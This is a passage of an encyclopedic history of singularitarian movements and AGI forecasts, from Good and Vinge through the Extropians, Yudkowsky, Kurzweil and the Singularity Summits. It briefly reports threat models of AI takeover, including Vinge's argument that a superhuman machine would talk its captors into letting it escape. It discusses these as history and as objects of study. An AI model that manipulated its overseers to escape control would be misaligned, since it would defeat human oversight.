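# Singularitarian communities and the standing of near-term AGI forecasts

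## What is expected, and what would make it mainstream or fringe

Singularitarians expect a technological singularity and organise their actions around it. The singularity is a point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. The first singularitarian groups formed in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists. As of 2026, people who share much of this expectation run leading AI companies and press legislatures for new laws, though many reject the label. Much of the current debate is about an earlier step, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do at least as well as they do. Near-term AGI means AGI within about ten years of when someone is speaking, and a timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

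Outsiders often ask whether this expectation is mainstream or fringe. The answer varies, partly because the expectation combines several claims that a person can hold separately, and partly because people use "mainstream" in at least four senses.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

The hope for AGI is older than the term, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 he wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people wherever an operation needs intelligence. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition focused on how a system learns rather than the work it could take over, requiring some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve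 problems unknown when the system was built.

Definitions of AGI keep multiplying. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with tests borrowed from human psychology. They score ten equally weighted abilities and say they are measuring human-level minds, not economic value. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

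Whether AGI already exists depends on which of these definitions is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence about machines replacing labour, which nobody had supplied. The paper has a single author and uses evidence from 2024 and 2025, so its particular verdicts deserve little weight. The disagreement between them is more informative, because they all concern the same systems. Wording matters as much in forecasts. In the expert survey the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but 2116 for the full automation of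 labour, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

Even an agreed list of abilities doesn't settle how well a system must perform to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Either could reasonably be called AGI, but they might arrive years apart.

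Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, defines it a little more broadly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

AGI is usually expected to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI and so speeds up further progress. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term more strictly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The process has started by the looser definition, but Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" by the stricter one.

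When the speed-up is extreme, people call it an intelligence explosion, but self-improvement need not lead to one. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *r* further improvements of about the same size. Starting from one improvement, the total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + … If *r* is 0.5, the total levels off at 2, and if *r* is 0.9, it levels off at 10. If *r* is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on *r*, which nobody can yet measure well and which may fall as the easy improvements run out.

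The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on which improvements are needed to sustain it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI improving software, chip technology and chip production. Improving software takes only as long as training a new model, whereas expanding chip production requires building factories. If software improvements are enough, the explosion could happen inside existing data centres, but if all three are needed, it can go only as fast as factories are built.

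### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were conflating three separate ideas under the word "Singularity". He described a modest core version and a strong version of each.

The first idea, accelerating change, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. The second idea, the event horizon, is associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. It holds that once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes far stranger than new gadgets could make it. In the strong version, we can't predict that future at all, just as you can't know where a chess computer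 will move unless you play as well as it does. The third idea, the intelligence explosion, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Its core is the feedback loop, and in its strong version *r* exceeds 1.

The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable, and is also assuming that faster minds would leave the trend unchanged. Refuting Kurzweil's curves therefore does not refute Good's feedback argument, and someone who says that change is accelerating is not necessarily predicting an intelligence explosion.

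### Three claims, each with a direction and a speed

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers a more useful division for the present debate. He attributes three claims to many people who work on AI and AI safety, and to many in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements concerned with better reasoning and with doing the most good:

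1. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades.

Each claim combines a view about where things are heading with a view about how fast and how far they will go, and one can accept the first but reject the second. Williams, a sympathetic sceptic, thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to the second.

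Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It added that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. People there still chose most of the problems. This is good evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, at least inside one company, but it doesn't establish how fast that will happen. Anthropic describes one possible future in which humans keep setting research directions while AI does nearly everything else, and another in which AI sets the directions too and fully automates its own improvement. A person who expects the first accepts that AI will transform AI research but rejects full recursive self-improvement.

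On the step to superintelligence, Bensinger and colleagues argue from precedent that once computers can do a task at all, they soon do it much better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a machine can play itself millions of times. Much intellectual work has none of these features. Progress can also be very uneven. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are out of date, but the pattern suggests that machines might pass the best humans in one field after another over many years, rather than in everything at once.

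The case for expecting society to transform slowly rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose AI makes four fifths of the work of developing a drug ten times faster, and the remaining fifth consists of waiting to see what happens to patients. The whole then goes about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not push the gain past 5. Anthropic cites the law to caution against assuming that faster laboratories will mean a fast-changing world. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets. Anthropic therefore declines to assert the third claim, although it takes the first very seriously.

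The third claim can also come partly true without the other two. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities froze at their 2026 level, because most organisations have barely begun to use the AI that already exists.

People can agree more easily on a forecast that gives a direction but no date. "AI will do more and more AI research" has no deadline, and hardly any observation could refute it. Adding a date makes the claim easier to prove wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. That forecast can be checked, though at 60% a single miss would count only mildly against the forecaster.

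### Four yardsticks for "mainstream"

A view may be mainstream because a large share of relevant specialists hold it, a large share of the public hold it, powerful institutions use it as a premise, or scholarly journals and conferences treat it as a normal research subject. These conditions often occur together, as they do for plate tectonics, and then there is no need to specify which one is meant.

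A forecast can be mainstream by some measures and fringe by others. Suppose a small group of chemists predicts that a new cement will replace the ordinary kind within fifteen years. One materials scientist in ten agrees, and the field's journals print little about the idea except rebuttals. But a popular television series has persuaded six people in ten, and three governments have included the new cement in their building plans. The forecast is mainstream with the public and institutions, but fringe among specialists and in scholarly publishing.

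Something like this has happened with AGI. In 2025, Tech Policy Press published *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. The rest of the title is a question about why policymakers were acting otherwise.

None of these measures is easy to interpret. Which specialists are relevant depends on the claim. Machine-learning researchers know most about the automation of AI research, but the speed of social change is at least as much a question for economists and historians. Poll respondents may never have considered the question before. An institution can plan for something it thinks fairly unlikely, as people do when they buy fire insurance. For example, Anthropic is studying how rival companies could verify that all of them had paused AI development. That work makes sense if full recursive self-improvement is a real possibility, and the document describing the work says that such self-improvement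 is not inevitable.

Publication has become a weaker signal too. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) describes more early, unreviewed papers than anyone can keep up with, and social media influencers who help decide which ones researchers find and cite. A long list of papers about AGI shows that the topic is acceptable to discuss, but not that researchers expect AGI soon, and some of the papers are critiques of the idea. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns of an "illusion of consensus" around a term whose meaning researchers dispute.

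### Boundary-work

People also fight over the line between serious and unserious. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary-work. He studied how scientists draw the line when they describe science to the public and to politicians, and what they gain by it. Philosophers had long looked instead for a feature that sets science apart, such as Karl Popper's criterion that evidence could refute a scientific theory. Gieryn found that scientists typically draw the line when they want to extend their authority into areas that others claim, keep rivals from sharing that authority, or protect their independence from outside control.

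Scientists describe science differently depending on whom they are competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and places in the universities for science. He presented it as practical and tied to observable fact when competing with the clergy. When competing with engineers, who could claim most of the useful inventions, he presented it as a noble, theoretical pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for emphasizing whichever side helped his case, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

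Gieryn's example of exclusion is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the public regarded its champion, George Combe, as a scientist. Anatomists replied that his theory was too vague to test, that he had religious and political ambitions, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. When a critic challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt and could not judge fairly. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

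Critics and believers make similar moves in the AGI debate. The 2024 position paper opens with Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who set out the norms of science, and then objects to Google DeepMind's description of a geometry-solving program as a "milestone" towards AGI. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport claimed in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligence. Evidence can bear on that claim, but the "fairy tale" label only associates the idea with children's stories. Among believers, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay separated his three schools, which had premises and conclusions, from a fourth meaning that he thought careless readers had made up, in which "crazy nerds" await "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing".

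Boundary-work, the dispute over who counts as an expert, also affects how people measure whether a forecast is mainstream. Expert opinion looks different depending on whether employees of AI companies are counted as specialists or as salespeople, and each side has an interest in that choice.

"Fringe" describes an idea's social standing. That standing is some evidence about whether the idea is true, because specialists usually have reasons for rejecting an idea, and their rejection should count for more where they have a good record on similar questions. But it isn't conclusive. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined disputes as different as cold fusion and organic farming and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from the rest. Phrenology rested on the principle that the brain is the organ of the mind, which is now commonplace, and physiological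 psychology adopted some of the phrenologists' ideas while Combe remained an outsider. Rejection isn't evidence in an idea's favour either. Combe liked to compare himself with Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whom the experts of their day had also rejected, but he was wrong that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character.

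## 1965 to 2012: From an argument about machines to a named movement

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two talked there about thinking machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good contributed a mechanism by which this could happen, which he named the intelligence explosion.

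Good worked out his argument over several years. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years came after our ancestors took human form. He therefore thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

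Good expressed more doubt in his 1962 chapter than his later reputation suggests. He thought machines would probably not hit a ceiling, but he allowed that they might, and that they would then be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. In a footnote, he wondered whether brains above a certain size become unmanageable, as businesses and countries can.

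Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form people still quote:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
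4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Much of this is true by definition. A machine that outdid everyone at law and chemistry but designed mediocre computers would not count as ultraintelligent in Good's sense. But the definition gives no reason to think that anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine, or that its successors will keep improving by worthwhile amounts. On the first point, Good again argued from cost. He wrote that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He had no measurements to support that figure, and none existed in 1965. He simply asserted the second point, with the word "unquestionably".

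In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the assumption behind that word the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how it might fail. Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation leads to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is still smarter than its designer, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. This is the case of *r* = 0.5 again, and since Good's four steps are compatible with it, they don't establish an explosion by themselves.

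They don't give a date either. Good wrote separately that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, a much more cautious forecast than 1978.

People who quote the argument also tend to drop parts of it, two of which Barrat restores in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also made the famous line about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The worry about control was therefore there from the beginning, though Good mentioned it only in a subordinate clause. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for an award ceremony, where it was not read aloud. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" should read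 "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines from taking over.

### Vinge attaches a window

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to the subject partly through writing science fiction. When he and his colleagues tried to set stories in the future by extending current technology, they kept arriving at minds they couldn't write about. He introduced the term "singularity" for this in a 1983 opinion piece. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, but apparently about technological progress in general rather than superhuman minds.

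Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge rather liked the third possibility. He thought it easier to build on human minds than to understand what they are and then build one. One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

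Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike most predictions of this kind, his included a latest date.

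Vinge's window depends on the assumptions that the machines need roughly as much computing power as a brain, that someone knows roughly how much that is, and that the software will follow without too long a delay. None of this was settled at the time. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines at which most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years, well inside Vinge's window, and a ten-billionfold gap closes in about 66, almost three decades after the window ends.

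He also described what failure would look like. If the sceptics were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

Vinge was much firmer that people could not choose to avoid the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also did not think people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do, and judged that the prisoner would eventually talk the captors into something that allowed an escape. The claim about competition recurs throughout this history.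 Good drew a gloomy conclusion from it in 1998, while Vinge hoped that people could still influence how things began, and the first singularitarians took it as a reason to hurry.

### The Extropians

AI was a secondary interest for the people who took up these ideas in the 1990s. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, choosing the name as a rough opposite of entropy. More had studied at Oxford and moved to California for a doctorate in philosophy. The Extropy Institute, which grew up around the magazine, promoted "transhumanism", the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. It taught five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last phrase comes from free-market economics, and most Extropians were libertarians. Many had also arranged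 to be frozen when they died, in the hope that later medicine would revive them.

The best contemporary account for outsiders is *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*. McClellan found that the institute was a room upstairs in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. The movement was mostly active on the list, where members posted long essays every night. McClellan noted that earlier avant-garde groups had needed a café. He met people who planned to copy their minds into computers, and More told him that private ownership of the oceans and the air would reduce pollution. The article's introduction called the group "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

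McClellan said it was hard not to dismiss the Extropians as "techno-nuts", and their handshakes, T-shirts and invented surnames probably hurt their credibility. But he also reported hearing scientists at respectable American laboratories discuss the same ideas. He named neither the scientists nor the laboratories, so this is thin evidence about what researchers believed. Still, it fits a pattern that recurs later, in which people consider an idea in private but dismiss its public advocates.

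The singularity was one Extropian topic among many, and Extropians were already estimating its date. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, gave the most common guess as about 2035 and included a calculation based on hardware. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. A good chip in 1998 managed about 2 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy a hundred computers, which brought the total to 2 × 10¹² and left a gap of about 50,000 times. Closing it would take sixteen doublings, or 32 years at two years per doubling, which gives 2030. The calculation leaves out software, without which machines that matched a brain's raw switching rate still could not do an engineer's work.

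### What it took to be a Singularitarian

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term to people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about. An economist who expected superintelligence by 2020 but did not work towards it would be a Singularitarian only under the earlier definition.

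Yudkowsky had come to the subject as a teenager, and in 1996 he published a calculation, quoted by Chalmers, that starts from computing speed doubling every two years. Once AIs do the design work, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite within four years. Everyone involved knew that infinite speed is physically impossible. A more practical problem is that making processors also requires building factories, and doubling the designers' speed does not double the construction crew's. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 on the basis of such hardware trends, and by 2010 he had marked the page obsolete.

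Yudkowsky's *Principles* lists four principles that define a Singularitarian and five that describe what members of the community tended to think. The defining principles require little agreement about what the singularity is. Someone could expect enormous economic growth or a planet turned into computers and still qualify. They do require activism, which Yudkowsky graded at 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many people at the time, activism meant waiting for something to do.

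The other two defining principles limited who could use the name. Singularitarians had to regard the singularity as a natural event that people cause with technology. Someone who also believed it was the Christian Armageddon could join, provided they mentioned this at most once and kept it out of the engineering. Singularitarians also had to want the singularity for everybody. A person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Someone who believed that superintelligence would exterminate humanity could qualify, as long as they expected to die with everyone else. Yudkowsky said openly that these rules were meant to protect the idea from "loonies" who would turn up if it went public. This was boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, though the scientific establishment had not yet noticed the Singularitarians enough to exclude them.

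Formally, nobody was in charge. Under the principle of independence, each member was supposed to pursue the singularity as a personal goal and carry on alone if all the others died in an accident. If Alice paid for Bob's plan and Bob hired Carol to write the program, none of them owed the others gratitude or obedience, because each was using the others for a purpose they shared. Yudkowsky conceded that it was not yet clear how well this would work.

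He also argued for speed. He thought someone would eventually create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and he most feared a short worldwide war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom. A superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also pointed out that 150,000 people were dying every day, and he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the result. He believed that banning dangerous technologies would only hand them to rogue states and terrorists, so Singularitarians should not try to hold back technologies they disliked. Each part of this argument can be disputed, but all of it depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would probably treat people well, or at least be better for them than a nanotechnological war. Without that assumption, the daily deaths are not enough to justify hurrying, because hurrying could kill everyone else too.

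A companion document, Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, told newcomers that Singularitarians did not want to convert the public, only to find the few people who could help write the program. Worley wrote that all of them expected the singularity by around 2030, and that most agreed that if it had not come by then, a catastrophe had probably prevented it. This view leaves out the possibility that 2030 arrives with neither a singularity nor a catastrophe because the problem is harder than it looked. For further questions, Worley recommended the Extropian list or SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for people already past the basics. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate without alarm.

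### From hastening AI to fearing it

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Its original purpose was to build a superintelligence quickly. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a "Friendly" one, whose goals would remain good for people as it grew more capable.

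Documents from the period show the change half complete. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical in a way that meant kindness and love. He still thought it would probably be super-ethical, but said it was unknown whether that meant kindness and love. The revision kept the case for speed. Worley's FAQ likewise rated the chance of things going wrong as high and predicted that research on Friendly AI would lower it within a few years, but still advocated reaching the singularity as soon as possible.

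*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe. The institute no longer aimed to hasten one. The paper still started from Good's 1965 argument, and little of the forecast had to change. The feedback loop that was once expected to save everyone from ageing and war might now put an indifferent machine in charge before anyone could correct it. Anyone who found the loop implausible would have been equally unconvinced by both versions.

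This also made the word "Singularitarian" awkward. Yudkowsky had defined it as a friend of the singularity, but the leading Singularitarian organisation was now mainly trying to prevent the singularity from killing people.

### Kurzweil's law

The public mostly learned about the singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition. His argument rests more on a trend in technology as a whole than on a machine redesigning itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of technology supplies better tools for creating the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that this rate doubles about every ten years.

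If the pace of progress doubles every decade, the 2000s yield 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the 2010s yield 40, and the first half of the 2020s, at eight times the 2000 rate, yields another 40. That makes a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which is the figure Kurzweil gives. By 2100 the total is 20,460 years, close to the "twenty thousand" he is known for. Both results require crediting each decade with the speed it reaches at its end. If the speed rises smoothly, the century of progress takes about 30 years and the total for the twenty-first century is nearer 15,000. Kurzweil also thought that the doubling time was shrinking, which could make up the difference.

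A factor of a third hardly matters when the totals are so large. A year of progress is harder to define. Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but there is no neutral way to decide which events belong on that list or whether the web should count as much as the wheel. Recent inventions are also easier to remember. The Extropian FAQ mentions that such a selection bias might explain a similar pattern of ever more frequent milestones.

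His data on computing are better. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and roughly every year by the time he was writing. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each by 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He argued that errors in the brain estimate would not matter much, and on his assumptions he was right, because even a thousandfold underestimate would add only ten doublings, or about ten years.

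Kurzweil's best-known dates come from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a person. He set the singularity at 2045, when he thought the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The sixteen-year gap sets him apart from Good and the early Yudkowsky, who expected human-level AI to start a runaway process almost at once. Kurzweil expected progress to continue along much the same curve as before.

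Kurzweil argued that computing would keep improving exponentially because a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. This was his answer to the usual objection that exponential trends end, as when rabbits introduced to Australia multiply until they run out of food. He agreed that any particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, and he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. He counted electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits as the first five such technologies in computing, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

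This is a real answer to the claim that progress in computing will end when one kind of chip reaches its limits. But four successful handovers are a small number on which to base a law, and a successor has to exist and be affordable when it is needed. The more serious difficulty is that faster hardware doesn't provide the software. Kurzweil accepted this too, and proposed to copy the design of the human brain, eventually by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries to scan it from the inside. He thought the robots would be ready by 2030. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found estimates based on copying the brain overoptimistic. He also considered hardware trends a poor guide, because the main obstacle had always been finding the right algorithms.

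### The Singularity Summits

In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute ran each year until 2012. The first took place at Stanford University, and later ones alternated between the San Francisco area and New York.

The summit programmes show who was willing to share a stage with the movement. Max More spoke in 2006, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had been sceptical of predictions measured in decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007. The 2008 speakers included Intel's chief technology officer and the science journalist John Horgan, who thought the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were then starting the company DeepMind,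 both spoke in 2010. Vinge spoke at the last summit, as did the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

By these years, an established scientist could discuss the singularity in public with little risk to their reputation. That was not obviously true in 1995, when McClellan attended an Extropian meeting in a Los Angeles apartment. Accepting an invitation isn't an endorsement, and several of these people came to disagree, but scientists would not normally fly across the country to debate a theory they considered pseudoscience.

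Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley to prepare leaders for accelerating change. It was not an accredited university, and it did not try to build a superintelligence or make one safe. It was aimed at executives and entrepreneurs, who could find Kurzweil's curves useful without having a view on what happens when machines design their own successors. In December 2012 it bought the Singularity Summit and the Singularity Institute's name from the institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month.

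### How AI researchers and philosophers answered

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on long-term AI futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all of its about two dozen members were established AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and none were from the Singularity Institute. The panel's work ended with a meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering.

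In their interim report that August, the chairs described general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They called for more research on predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested that scientists explain to the public why they considered the radical outcomes unlikely. The report was the closest thing to an official answer in this period, and according to it, leading researchers did not expect an intelligence explosion. However, the chairs had picked the members and summarised their discussion rather than conducting a survey, and they did not say how many members dissented or how low a probability "unlikely" meant.

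"AGI" was marginal in the same years, for related reasons. Most researchers worked on defined problems, such as recognising speech or planning a route, where they could measure progress from year to year. They had no comparable measure for general intelligence. The goal was also associated with past failures. According to Chalmers, pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions, and disappointment had followed each time. Funding had collapsed more than once as a result, so a young researcher had little to gain from sounding like those pioneers. Using a separate term also implied that everyone else had abandoned the original goal of AI, which risked offending them. People who used the term set up their own conference in 2008. Several of them, including Ben Goertzel, were also regulars at the Singularity Summit, so the research programme and the movement looked like much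 the same group to sceptical colleagues.

These were good reasons for caution, but they concern the record of past forecasts and professional risk more than Good's argument itself. Chalmers thought that academics had mostly ignored the argument, perhaps because it seemed so speculative, and he regretted this. Even his own paper came partly from the movement, since it grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 summit.

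Chalmers restated the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise assumes that no "defeaters" intervene, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

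He based the first premise mainly on the brain, which appears to be a machine, and people can in principle emulate machines. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers with foresight could do it faster. The second premise requires a method of creating minds that people can improve to create more intelligent ones. Some methods don't allow this. He noted that better sex does not produce cleverer babies, and a perfect emulation of a brain is only as clever as the brain. But people can usually improve a learning algorithm, so he thought that an AI created by machine learning would soon have a smarter successor. The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

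Chalmers also addressed the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity. The argument requires only some ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and the others people care about. But an explosion in programming skill would lead to an explosion in science only if the two are linked closely enough. Chalmers did not take that link for granted, though he found it more plausible for science than for happiness.

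Chalmers's timelines were far from the movement's. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, or before 2040. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers replied to a symposium of 26 contributions in a second article, *The Singularity*. The paper gave philosophers a version of Good's argument that they could discuss in a journal without embarrassment.

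## 2013 to 2022: How the expectation entered AI laboratories

### The word "singularity" drops out

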